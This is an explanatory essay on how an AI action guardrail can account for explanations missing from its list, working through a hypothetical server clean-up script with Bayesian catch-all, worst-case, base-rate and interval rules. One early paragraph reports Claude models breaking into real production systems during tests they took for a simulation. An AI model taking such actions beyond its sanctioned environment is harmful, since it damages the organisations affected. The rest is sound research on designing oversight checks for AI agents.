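# Unknown explanations in an AI harm guardrail: worst-case, base-rate and interval rules

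## The approval decision and the explanations it leaves out

An AI guardrail checks each action an AI agent proposes and approves or refuses it before the agent carries it out. In some proposed designs, the guardrail keeps a list of possible explanations of the situation, estimates the probability that the action causes harm under each one, combines these estimates, and refuses the action if the result is too high. The list can be incomplete. A guardrail that allows for this needs an estimate of how likely the action is to cause harm if every explanation on the list is false. It can assume harm, use the frequency of harm in comparable cases, or keep a range of values and base its decision on the whole range.

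Suppose that an agent asks to run a clean-up script on a server. The script deletes old files and stops idle programs. The server carries the label "test machine", and its logs show no activity for a month. The guardrail has two explanations of these facts. Either the machine is disposable and anyone could wipe it without loss, or a developer still keeps some work on it. On both explanations the machine is isolated, so any damage stays where it is. The truth is something else: the server shares a folder with live systems that customers depend on, and the script will empty that folder. (The example and its figures are hypothetical.)

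Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes a real mistake of this kind. The company's Claude models broke into the production systems of three organisations during tests whose prompts described a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, and for most of each run the models treated the real machines they reached as part of the exercise.

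### From explanations to a harm estimate

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate AI system that makes predictions but pursues no goals. The system computes the probability of various harms from a candidate action, then allows or blocks the action according to people's tolerance for risk. An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), defines a guardrail more precisely as an algorithm that takes an action and its context and determines whether the action is admissible. For example, it may reject the action when the estimated harm exceeds a threshold C. This threshold is the harm limit, the highest estimated chance of harm at which the guardrail still approves. For the server, let C be 0.01, or one in a hundred.

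The guardrail combines the explanations by weighting each one, and it calculates the weights with Bayes' rule. Each explanation has a prior, which is its probability before the evidence, and a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. The guardrail multiplies the two and rescales the products to add up to one. This gives the posteriors, the probabilities after the evidence, which are the weights. If the priors are 0.75 for the disposable machine and 0.25 for the developer's machine, and a month of silence has a probability of 0.6 on the first and 0.2 on the second, the products are 0.45 and 0.05, so the posteriors are 0.9 and 0.1.

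Suppose the script has a 0.0005 chance of causing harm on a disposable machine and a 0.0055 chance on a developer's machine. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.0055 = 0.001. This is the known harm estimate, p, which is the chance of harm averaged over the represented explanations, given that one of them is true. An explanation is "represented" if the guardrail has stated it and given it a probability. Papers usually call explanations hypotheses or theories. Since 0.001 is a tenth of the limit, the guardrail approves the script. Bengio and colleagues call a guardrail that averages like this a posterior predictive guardrail, and they compare it with guardrails that use the most cautious theory that is still plausible.

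The calculation leaves out the shared-folder explanation, in which the machine is forgotten but still has a live connection. Such a machine would probably be as quiet as a disposable one, so the explanation's likelihood might also be 0.6. But an explanation that nobody has stated in effect has a prior of zero, so its posterior is zero whatever its likelihood. More evidence of the same kind makes the problem worse. If a second silent month has the same likelihoods as the first, the posterior of the disposable machine rises to about 0.96 and p falls to about 0.0007, while the actual danger to the shared folder is unchanged.

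### The guarantee and its condition

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that a guardrail can put an upper bound on the true chance of harm without knowing which theory is true. The first version of the result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed process. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does, so an action that is safe enough by that theory is safe enough in reality. They prove that some number of observations is enough, but don't give the number. The second version drops the independence assumption. The guardrail takes the highest harm estimate among the theories with enough posterior weight, and with a probability fixed in advance, say 95%, that estimate is never below the true chance of harm.

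Both versions require that the true theory has a prior above zero. In the second version, a theory has enough weight if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. For the 95% guarantee, α has to be smaller than 5% of the true theory's prior. If that prior were one in a thousand, α would have to be below one in 20,000, which would let in many far-fetched theories and make the guardrail refuse more. If the prior is zero, no α is small enough. So whoever sets α has to know or guess the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true.

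In the paper's own experiment, the condition holds by construction. An agent chooses among ten levers whose payoffs depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. It starts with an equal prior on each of the 1,024 possible strings, so the true string always starts with a prior of 1/1,024. Nobody has a complete list of the ways companies set up their servers.

Bengio and colleagues consider what happens when the true theory is missing from the set. With independent observations, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth, where two theories are close if they give the observations similar probabilities (measured by relative entropy). But as long as no harm has shown up in the data, the disposable machine and the machine with the shared folder are very close in this sense, because the logs show nothing in either case, even though the script does very different amounts of harm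 on the two machines. Bengio and colleagues also list as an open problem whether bounds could be derived from partial explanations, which might remove the need for a positive prior on a single model that is correct about everything.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with several authors from the research organisation LawZero, also leaves the gap open. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that their training method would rarely produce a predictor that lets serious harm past its guardrail, which in this paper works with the log-odds of harm. But they measure safety relative to the Bayesian posterior, and they state explicitly that this differs from measuring it against the world. They treat whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to assess the relevant hazards correctly as a separate question,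 "not settled by our theorems". In the case of the clean-up script, a predictor that matched the guardrail's posterior perfectly would still put the chance of harm at 0.001.

### The catch-all

The usual remedy is to add the hypothesis that none of the represented explanations is true, which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. The guardrail assigns it a probability r, the reserved probability, and divides the remaining 1 − r among the represented explanations.

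A catch-all is needed because probabilities add up to one only if all the possibilities are in the sum. The statistician Barnard made this point in forum remarks printed in 1962 and reposted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). He also thought it "just not true" that anyone can ever enumerate every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. If he is right, there is no basis for giving a guardrail's represented explanations a total probability of one, which leaves none for the explanations it omits.

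*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example of what can go wrong. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five dishes test positive. On her assumptions, five infections are 3.2 million times more likely in the careless kitchen. Yet even there the chance of five infections is only about one in 3,000, and the result prompts her to consider a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated. So a posterior very close to one may show only that an explanation is much more probable than the others on the list. The inspector had reason to look beyond her list because her evidence was improbable under both of her original hypotheses, but a month of silence on a test machine does not look strange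 and so gives no such reason.

The idea of a catch-all goes back at least to the philosopher Abner Shimony. Wenmackers and Romeijn report that he proposed it in 1970 as a way for Bayesians to stay open-minded, and suggested giving it no numerical prior. John Earman later described it as a well of probability for theories that nobody has thought of yet. When someone thinks of one, it takes its probability from the catch-all, and the old theories keep what they had. If an engineer adds "the server shares a folder with live systems" to the guardrail's list, the new explanation takes its probability from r, and the probability of the disposable-machine explanation doesn't change. Earman was not satisfied with this, because less probability is left for each later theory, and a radically new theory may require resetting all the probabilities.

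A guardrail cannot easily follow Shimony in leaving the catch-all without a number, because it has to compare a total with C and so needs at least a range for r. The best-known argument that r should be large comes from Kyle Stanford. In a 2006 book, he argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that were at least as plausible, given their evidence, as the ones they believed. He calls these unconceived alternatives and thinks that our fundamental theories probably have them too. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, a paper in *Synthese*, explains what this would mean in probabilities. If there is likely to be an unconceived theory as plausible as the best available one, the catch-all should have about the same probability as the best theory. Then, even if every other available theory is eliminated, the probability of the best one cannot rise above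 about one half.

But *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* also disputes Stanford's evidence, arguing that it shows at most that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when they exist, not that such alternatives probably do exist. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that how likely they are depends on things like the structure of the scientific community and the time since the theory first appeared. Stanford's argument is also about fundamental science, so there is little reason to apply a figure of one half to a labelled server. The weaker point still applies: not having thought of another explanation is poor evidence that there is none, and how poor depends on who has looked and for how long.

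Another problem with the catch-all, probably a more serious one for a guardrail, is that "none of the above" makes no definite prediction. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* gives the example of the hypothesis that the earth's rotation fully explains the sun's apparent motion. With suitable background assumptions, this hypothesis has definite consequences for whether nearby stars seem to shift position over the year. Its negation has none, because the stars would seem to shift in some of the cases where the hypothesis is false but not in others. The server's catch-all similarly includes both the shared folder, where the script does real damage, and a machine whose owner has already copied everything elsewhere and forgotten to switch it off, where the script does none. The catch-all therefore doesn't determine a chance of harm as a represented explanation does, so someone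 has to supply it from outside. The unknown harm rate, u, is this chance of harm if the catch-all is true.

### Total harm, the cutoff and the break-even rate

Once r and u are in place the rest is short. Either one of the represented explanations is true, which has probability 1 − r, or none of them is, which has probability r. In the first case the chance of harm is p and in the second it is u. By the ordinary rules of probability,

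total harm = (1 − r)p + ru.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same decomposition to scientific reports on catastrophic risks. It argues that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the chance assuming the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument, which the report left out.

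Their two cases differ slightly from the guardrail's. An argument can be unsound because of an arithmetic mistake, and a guardrail could likewise have the true explanation on its list and still get the average wrong. The reserved probability r covers only the case in which the true explanation is missing from the list, not this kind of error.

Ord and colleagues also consider an objection that applies here. Admitting more uncertainty might just as well lower the estimate as raise it. Subtracting p from the total shows when each happens:

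total harm − p = r(u − p).

The catch-all raises the estimate if u is above p and lowers it if u is below p. *Probing the Improbable* replies that when a report's figure is extremely low, practically any figure for the case where its argument is flawed will be higher. That seems right for the clean-up script too, where p is one in a thousand, but it would not be right for an action that is already quite dangerous under the represented explanations.

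The guardrail approves an action if the total is no higher than C. Solving this condition for p gives a cutoff on the known harm estimate:

approve if p ≤ (C − ru)/(1 − r).

One can also hold p fixed and solve for the value of u at which the total exactly equals the limit. This is the break-even harm rate:

break-even rate = (C − (1 − r)p)/r.

For the clean-up script, let r be 0.02, with C = 0.01 and p = 0.001 as before. The represented explanations contribute 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098 to the total, which leaves 0.00902 of the limit for the catch-all. Dividing this by 0.02 gives a break-even rate of 0.451. The guardrail should therefore approve the script if it would cause harm in up to 45.1% of the situations missing from the list (weighted by how likely they are), and refuse it if the share is higher. Nobody has to know u exactly to make this decision. Two engineers who put it at 5% and 30%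 would both let the script run.

| Unknown harm rate u | Total harm for the script | Cutoff on p | Decision at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00098 | 0.0102 | approve |
| 0.1 | 0.00298 | 0.0082 | approve |
| 0.451 | 0.01 | 0.001 | approve, exactly at the limit |
| 0.8 | 0.01698 | below zero | refuse |
| 1 | 0.02098 | below zero | refuse |

If the catch-all contained only the shared folder, u would be high, perhaps 0.8, and the guardrail would refuse. But the catch-all also contains harmless possibilities, and the guardrail cannot determine which possibility is true, so u is lower and the guardrail approves.

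When the break-even rate falls outside the range from 0 to 1, u makes no difference to the decision. Above 1, the guardrail approves even if every missing explanation means certain harm. Below 0, the represented explanations alone are enough for a refusal. The break-even rate depends heavily on r. If r is 0.005, the rate for the script is about 1.8, so the guardrail approves whatever u is. If r is one half, as Stanford's argument would suggest for fundamental physics, the rate drops to 0.019, and the guardrail can approve only if it is confident that fewer than 2% of the missing situations are harmful.

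### What the choice of rule changes

The three rules for unknown explanations differ in how they set u. The worst-case rule sets u to 1. The base-rate rule sets it to b, a frequency of harm from comparable cases. The interval rule gives u a set of possible values and uses the resulting range of totals in the decision.

Suppose first that r and u are the same for every action the guardrail sees. Then the total is p multiplied by 1 − r, plus the constant ru, so an action with a higher p always has a higher total. The catch-all therefore cannot change how the guardrail ranks actions from safe to dangerous, and a rule can only change the cutoff. The guardrail makes the same decisions as one with no catch-all and a harm limit of (C − ru)/(1 − r). With r = 0.02 and a base rate of 0.1, its designers could have left out the catch-all and lowered the limit from 0.01 to about 0.0082. With the same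 r, the worst-case rule puts the cutoff below zero, so the guardrail refuses every action.

If u is between 0.05 and 0.4, the interval rule gives two cutoffs for p, about 0.0092 and 0.0020. An action with p below 0.0020 passes for every u in that range, and one with p above 0.0092 fails for every u in it. Between the cutoffs, the decision depends on the exact value of u, so the guardrail needs a further rule, such as escalating the action to a human or another check.

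Reserving probability for the unknown can also make the guardrail slightly more permissive, which its designers may not expect. This happens when a fixed u is lower than C, because the cutoff on p is then higher than C. With u at 0.005, for instance, the cutoff is about 0.0101, so an action with p = 0.01005 is over the limit without the catch-all but under it with the catch-all.

The assumption that r and u are the same for every action is convenient but hard to defend. Compare the clean-up script with a request to list the files on the same server, and suppose that p is 0.001 for both, so that no cutoff on p can separate them. If the server shares a folder with live systems, deleting files there is a disaster, while listing them is almost certainly harmless. With one value of u for all actions, the two requests get the same total and the same answer. With u at 0.6 for the script and 0.01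 for the listing, the totals are about 0.0130 and 0.0012, so the guardrail refuses the script and approves the listing.

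## Estimating how much probability to reserve

So far the server's r of 0.02 has been an assumption. The obvious way to replace it with an estimate is to give the catch-all a prior and update it with Bayes' rule, like any other explanation. The prior is a matter of judgement, as the other priors are, but the likelihood is harder to set.

Let r₀ be the probability of the catch-all before the evidence, L the probability of the evidence averaged over the represented explanations, and x the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. Then

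r = r₀x / (r₀x + (1 − r₀)L).

For the month of silence on the server, L is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. Suppose r₀ is 0.02. If x is also 0.5, r stays at 0.02. If x is 1, r rises to about 0.039 and the break-even harm rate falls from 0.451 to about 0.23. If x is 0.05, r falls to about 0.002 and the guardrail approves the script whatever u is. So an engineer who puts u at 0.3 still needs to know x to decide whether to run the script. But the catch-all covers machines that would be silent and machines that would not, and nobody knows in what proportion.

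In *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990), the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon called the problem of finding the likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all "utterly intractable". In science, the catch-all contains every theory that nobody has thought of yet, so finding this likelihood would require predicting the future of science. In a longer essay, Salmon adds that some of these theories entail the present evidence and so give it a likelihood of one. This doesn't determine the likelihood under the catch-all as a whole.

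Because x cannot be more than 1, r at least has an upper bound, which is 0.039 in the server case. The bound is this low only because the silence was unsurprising. The food inspector's five positive test results had an average probability of about 0.00016 under her two hypotheses, so if she had started with r₀ = 0.02, her r could have ended up anywhere between 0 and 0.99.

### Comparing only the stated explanations

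Salmon avoids the problem by comparing theories with each other. The catch-all's prior and likelihood appear in the denominator of every theory's posterior, so they cancel when one posterior is divided by another:

posterior of T₁ / posterior of T₂ = (prior of T₁ × likelihood of T₁) / (prior of T₂ × likelihood of T₂).

On the server, the disposable machine is nine times as probable as the developer's machine, whatever the catch-all is like. This ratio is enough for a scientist who only has to choose between two theories. It is also enough to compute p, which depends only on the relative weights of the represented explanations. But a guardrail also needs the total, which the ratio doesn't determine. A ratio of nine to one fits posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1 with nothing in reserve, but it also fits 0.45 and 0.05 with an r of one half.

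The ratio also doesn't show when both theories explain the evidence badly. If a piece of evidence is a thousand times less probable than expected under both, their ratio doesn't change. Salmon describes the nineteenth-century dispute between the wave and particle theories of light. The optician David Brewster had discovered that some gases block light of one precise colour while letting through light of a very slightly different colour. Neither theory could plausibly explain this, and Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong at that point.

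Wenmackers and Romeijn's framework, open-minded Bayesianism, includes the catch-all but doesn't give it a number either. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood are symbols without values. They appear in the posterior of every stated hypothesis, so again only the ratios between those posteriors can be calculated. In the "silent" version, every probability is conditional on the truth being among the stated hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version most of the time and switching to the vocal version when someone thinks of a new hypothesis. The new hypothesis then gets a prior in retrospect, taken from the catch-all, and the old evidence counts for or against it. If the inspector gives contaminated test strips the same prior as each of her other two hypotheses, the old evidence makes them 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen.

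A guardrail could use this procedure. Suppose an engineer adds the shared folder to the list and gives it 4% of the list's prior. If the silence has a likelihood of 0.6 under that explanation, the explanation's posterior is about 4.8%. If the script also has a 0.8 chance of causing harm under that explanation, p rises from 0.001 to about 0.039, almost four times the limit. A posterior of about 1.1% would be enough for a refusal. The guardrail can therefore calculate how an explanation changes its estimate as soon as someone states it, but until then it has only the existing p. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation and say that their model concerns only conditional belief.

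Without an assigned number, the catch-all has the advantage that it cannot run out. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that Earman's worry about a shrinking reserve applies only if the catch-all has a definite value. A guardrail that fixes r at 0.02 therefore has this problem, and would have to top up the reserve from time to time by some rule that Bayes' theorem doesn't provide.

Adding hypotheses along the way can also undermine standard Bayesian learning's guarantee that, under suitable conditions, predictions eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal does not preserve this guarantee, and offers a modified version that preserves a form of it. With a guardrail, anyone can write an explanation after the fact that fits the old logs perfectly. If those logs count fully in favour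 of each new explanation, a stream of made-up ones could keep lowering the probability of the right one.

### Giving unknown alternatives a number

At least one paper in physics tries to put numbers on unknown theories. In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells (2024) ask how confident a physicist could reasonably be in supersymmetry, the hypothesis that every known particle has a partner with a different spin. "Low energy" means that the partners are light enough to show up below some stated energy. Dawid and Wells begin with four core theories, one for each combination of yes or no to supersymmetry and yes or no to grand unification (the idea that three of the fundamental forces are one force at very high energies). One of the four has to be true, so there is no need for a catch-all.

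Dawid and Wells then add five hypotheses, such as "some other viable theory explains why the forces seem to converge". Each can be present or absent in each of the four core theories, which gives 4 × 32 = 128 combinations. Four of the five hypotheses give a probability of one to the evidence they are meant to explain and don't change the probability of any other evidence. This solves the likelihood problem by definition, because Dawid and Wells specify an unknown theory by what it would explain.

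The priors are still guesses, though not arbitrary. Dawid and Wells assume that about one in forty theories that look as promising as supersymmetry did at the start will turn out to be viable. A neutral physicist in their model therefore gives most of the unknown explanations a probability of 0.025 each, while an optimist about existing theories gives them half as much and a pessimist twice as much. The optimist and the neutral physicist differ only in how probable they think the unknown explanations are. The results from the Large Hadron Collider lower the optimist's probability for supersymmetry from 0.82 to 0.61 and the neutral physicist's from 0.69 to 0.54. The pessimist, who also has lower priors for the core theories, ends at 0.19.

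These priors from particle physics need not be right for a server, but they show how sensitive the decision about the script would be to the choice of prior. Suppose "something not on the list explains the silence" has a likelihood of one.

| Prior for an unlisted explanation | Reserved probability r after the silence | Break-even harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.37 |
| 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.19 |
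| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.096 |

With u at 0.15, the optimist and the neutral engineer would approve the script and the pessimist would refuse it. The definition determines how well the unknown explanation fits the logs, but not how harmful the script would be if that explanation were true.

The four core theories may be the more useful idea to borrow. A guardrail could sort every possibility by whether this machine has a live connection to something people depend on. Both groups would still contain unknown details, but a possibility like the shared folder would now fall into a group with a prior, though somebody would still have to choose that prior.

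Salmon regards a prior as a rough estimate of how often hypotheses of a certain kind succeed, which suggests a way to estimate r₀. For a guardrail, one could take a random sample of 1,000 past requests, have people find out what was really going on in each, and count how often the true explanation was missing from the guardrail's list. If it was missing in 20 cases, r₀ would be 0.02. The sample needs to be random because companies mostly investigate when something has gone wrong, and a missing explanation is most likely in those cases.

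### Counting what a sampler has not yet produced

A cheaper method needs no investigators. Suppose the guardrail samples its explanations, for instance by asking a language model 1,000 times to explain the facts about the server. Some explanations come up hundreds of times, and 20 come up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next sample is a new explanation at 20/1,000 = 0.02.

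Of the 1,000 samples, 20 had an explanation that appeared in none of the other 999. Since 2% of the samples were new compared with the rest, the next one should have about a 2% chance of being new. The estimate is rough because 20 is a small count, and another thousand samples could easily contain 13 or 27 such explanations.

This figure estimates the share of the sampler's own output that has not appeared yet. It equals the probability that the truth is missing, and so is a suitable value for r, only if the sampler produces explanations as often as they are true in situations like this one. If the language model never generates the explanation that a test machine might share a folder with live systems, that possibility adds nothing to the estimate, however many samples the guardrail draws. If the sampler gives the same explanation 1,000 times, the estimate is zero, which could mean that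 the situation is clear or that the sampler has a very narrow range.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the same explanation. If every change of wording counts as a new explanation, nearly all the samples will be unique and the estimate will be close to 1. If the guardrail sorts them only into "isolated" and "not isolated", the estimate will probably be 0. Good–Turing is still useful for deciding when to stop sampling, and if the sampler is otherwise good, the estimate is a reasonable minimum for r, though it cannot be used as a maximum.

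### What harmless outcomes do to r

Suppose the agent runs the script many times and nothing goes wrong. The guardrail ought to become less worried about what it has missed, and Bayes' rule can express this if the catch-all has a fixed harm rate. The catch-all then does predict something, namely that each run causes harm with probability u. Under the represented explanations that probability is p. If the runs are independent and p stays fixed, then after n harmless runs

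r after n runs = r(1 − u)ⁿ / [r(1 − u)ⁿ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Take r = 0.02, u = 0.05, p = 0.001 and 100 runs. The chance of 100 harmless runs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0059, if the catch-all is true, and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, if it is false. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.000118 and 0.887, so r falls to about 0.00013. The speed of the fall depends on u:

| Harmless runs | r if u = 0.005 | r if u = 0.05 | r if u = 0.5 | r if u = 1 |
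|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.0199 | 0.0190 | 0.0101 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0192 | 0.0122 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0135 | 0.00013 | practically 0 | 0 |

If the catch-all predicts certain and immediate harm, a single harmless run reduces r to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. A guardrail may set u to 1 as a precaution, even though nobody believes that every unknown explanation means disaster. If it also uses that u to update r, the first harmless run removes the precaution.

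A run that looks harmless is not evidence against delayed harm. Suppose the shared folder holds records that a billing system reads once a quarter. Everything looks fine for weeks after the script deletes them. If the catch-all predicts only delayed harm of this kind, it gives a harmless-looking run a probability of 1, slightly more than the 0.999 from the represented explanations. A hundred such runs would raise r from 0.02 to about 0.022. A guardrail should therefore count a run as harmless only after enough time has passed for the harm to show.

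The formula also assumes that each run is an independent draw. A u of 0.05 might instead mean that 5% of the missing situations are always harmful and the other 95% never are. One harmless run then rules out all the harmful situations, and later runs add no further evidence. After 100 runs, r is still about 0.021, but u has dropped to zero. For the next run on this server, both readings give nearly the same total, about 0.001. But if the guardrail carries r over to a new server, it would start from 0.00013 under the first reading and 0.021 under the second. The larger figure seems safer there, because harmless runs on one machine are weak evidence about how well anyone understands another.

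### Letting r depend on the case

Evidence can lower r only if the catch-all fits it worse than the represented explanations do. Astronomers looking for alien life have a similar problem, because some undiscovered natural process might explain any signal they find. Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, show that nobody can establish alien life at a given odds ratio unless the prior probability of such a process is below 1/(1 + odds ratio). For odds of ten to one, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. They advise astronomers to concentrate on experiments in areas where knowledge is nearly complete. For a guardrail, the corresponding advice is to use a low r only in familiar settings, such as a machine that its operators set up and documented last week, and a higher r for a server that nobody remembers.

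r should also depend on the action. This is less obvious, because the true explanation of the server is either on the list or not, whatever the agent wants to do. But the more an action can affect, the more an explanation has to get right before it counts as true for that action. "Isolated test machine" may be a good enough description for a request to list files but too vague for a request to delete them, where it matters who else uses each folder. The request can also be evidence against the description, which is probably wrong in some way if an agent wants to stop forty programs on a machine that is supposed to be idle.

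Poor fit is the most natural signal for raising r. If recent evidence is improbable under every represented explanation, as with Brewster's gases, the true explanation may well be one that isn't represented. A guardrail that handles thousands of requests might need a shortcut such as amortized Bayesian inference, in which a neural network trained on simulated data returns an approximate posterior for new data almost at once. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, a 2026 paper, includes a test for poor fit in this setting. The test measures the distance between the observed data and what the trained model predicts, and flags the data if that distance is above a threshold, which is set on held-out validation data to give a chosen rate of false alarms. In the paper's experiments, the test misses contamination too small to cross the threshold.

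Poor fit can also distort p. A paper on the software library *BayesFlow 2* (2026) compares trained networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower method that draws samples from the posterior. If the slower method converges, it returns the correct posterior for the assumed model, even when that model describes reality poorly. A network's output may drift away from that posterior when real data differ from its training simulations, and may then not correspond to any coherent use of Bayes' rule. So on an unfamiliar server, both the reserved probability and the weights on the represented explanations may be wrong.

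Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, study networks that compare several models, which is close to what a guardrail does with explanations. In two synthetic and two real case studies, estimating each model's parameters and deriving its probability from them worked better than having a network output the probabilities directly. When the likelihood was available, training the network further on real data to respect Bayes' rule made the results more robust, even when the models were badly wrong. These methods may give a guardrail a better p, but they don't provide the likelihood of the catch-all.

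Disagreement among samplers is another possible signal. If several of them give very different explanations of the same server, none of them models the situation well, and r should go up. Agreement is weaker evidence for a low r if the samplers all learned from the same data, because they may all miss the same explanations. Novelty, meaning how far a request is from anything the guardrail has handled before, can instead push r too high, because it will flag many requests that are unusual but well understood.

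To turn a signal into a value of r, the guardrail needs estimates of how often the signal appears when the list contains the true explanation and when it doesn't. Suppose r starts at 0.02, and an alarm goes off in 5% of cases where the list contains the true explanation and 40% of cases where it doesn't. After an alarm, r rises to about 0.14 and the script's break-even rate falls to about 0.065. Without an alarm, r falls to about 0.013 and the break-even rate rises to about 0.71. If u is 0.1, the alarm would change the decision from approve to refuse.

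The 5% false-alarm rate is easy to estimate by simulating cases from the represented explanations. The 40% is the probability of an alarm if the catch-all is true, so Salmon's problem applies to it too. Engineers can remove known explanations from the list and count how often the alarm goes off, but this only tests it on gaps they already know about. The shared folder probably wouldn't trigger the alarm, since the logs look just like those of a disposable machine. The guardrail would then lower r to 0.013 even though the true explanation is missing from its list.

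## Assuming that an unknown explanation means harm

However well a guardrail estimates r, it still needs a value for u. The worst-case rule sets u to 1, so every missing explanation counts as certain harm. The total becomes

total harm = (1 − r)p + r,

and the guardrail approves an action if

p ≤ (C − r)/(1 − r).

With r = 0.02, the clean-up script's total is about twice the limit. The guardrail refuses every action, even one with no chance of harm under either represented explanation, because the cutoff is negative whenever r is greater than C. With r = 0.005, the cutoff is 0.005/0.995, or about 0.00503, and the script passes because its total, about 0.006, is below the limit.

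The script passes as long as r is at most (C − p)/(1 − p), which is about 0.009, so the decision depends almost entirely on r. To be 95% confident that r is below 0.01, engineers would have to check about 300 randomly chosen past requests and find the true explanation on the guardrail's list every time. If it was missing once, they would need to check about 470.

Setting u = 1 requires no knowledge of the missing explanations. Since u can't be more than 1, the total is an upper bound. If r and p are right, the guardrail will never approve an action whose true total is above the limit, but it will refuse some actions that it would approve if u were known. It should use u = 1 only for this decision. If it also used u = 1 to update r, a single harmless run would reduce r to zero.

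### Certain harm and unlimited loss

"Worst case" could also mean the largest possible loss. A guardrail that uses the term in this sense has to estimate how much an action could lose as well as whether it does harm. Suppose a company accepts an expected loss of at most $1,000 per action, and the script's expected loss under the represented explanations is $100. Suppose also that r is 0.005. If the script could destroy at most $100,000 worth of data, the total expected loss is 0.995 × $100 + 0.005 × $100,000, or about $600, and the guardrail approves. If it could destroy $1 million worth, the total is about $5,100 and the guardrail refuses. The guardrail starts refusing when the largest possible loss exceeds about $180,000.

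The catch-all doesn't put a ceiling on the loss, so someone has to set one. The shared folder might hold last year's invoices or a hospital's patient records. Without a ceiling, any r above zero leads to a refusal, because some loss is always large enough to push the total over the limit. A guardrail that only estimates the chance of harm doesn't have this problem, because a probability can't exceed 1. But it gives a lost invoice and a lost hospital archive the same weight if both count as harm under its definition.

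### Choosing the most cautious plausible explanation

A guardrail can also apply a pessimistic rule to the explanations on its list. The two guarantees that Bengio and colleagues prove lead to two such rules. Both replace the average p with the harm estimate of a single explanation, but they choose that explanation differently.

The highest-product rule, from their Proposition 3.3, multiplies each explanation's posterior by its chance of harm. The product is 0.9 × 0.0005 = 0.00045 for the disposable machine and 0.1 × 0.0055 = 0.00055 for the developer's machine. The developer's machine has the higher product, so the guardrail compares the chance of harm on that machine, 0.0055, with the limit. That chance is more than five times p, but the script still passes.

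The reasoning behind the rule is short. With independent observations, the true explanation T eventually has the highest posterior on the list. Let S be the explanation with the highest product. Then

posterior of T × harm under S ≥ posterior of S × harm under S ≥ posterior of T × harm under T.

The first step holds because T has the highest posterior, and the second because S has the highest product. Dividing by the posterior of T shows that the chance of harm under S is at least as high as under T.

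The plausible-set rule, from Proposition 4.5, uses the highest chance of harm among the explanations with enough posterior weight. To find an explanation's share, divide its posterior by the sum of that posterior and all higher ones. The explanation stays in the set if its share is at least α. The disposable machine has the highest posterior, so its share is 1. The developer's machine has a share of 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1. If α is 0.05, both stay in the set and the estimate is 0.0055. If α is 0.2, only the disposable machine stays and the estimate drops to 0.0005.

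The 95% guarantee needs an α below 5% of the true explanation's prior, because that explanation's posterior can fall below its prior. Bengio and colleagues show that one divided by this posterior doesn't rise on average as data come in, and they compare it to a share price on which nobody can expect a profit. Such a price has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, since otherwise people could profit on average by buying at the start and selling at that point. The true explanation's posterior therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior.

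Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that needs no plausible set (Proposition 4.3). For the same 95% guarantee, the bound is the highest product divided by 5% of the true explanation's prior. With a highest product of 0.00055 and a prior of 0.001, the bound on the chance of harm is 11, which is useless because no probability is above 1.

Both cautious rules do better than averaging when a dangerous explanation is on the list but has little weight. Suppose an engineer adds the shared folder and gives it only 0.1% of the list's prior. After the month of silence, its posterior is about 0.0012. If the script has a 0.8 chance of causing harm there, p rises to about 0.002, and a guardrail that averages would approve the script. The highest-product rule picks the shared folder, which now has the highest product (0.0012 × 0.8 = 0.00096), so the guardrail refuses. The plausible-set rule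 with an α of 0.00004 also keeps the shared folder, so the guardrail refuses under that rule too.

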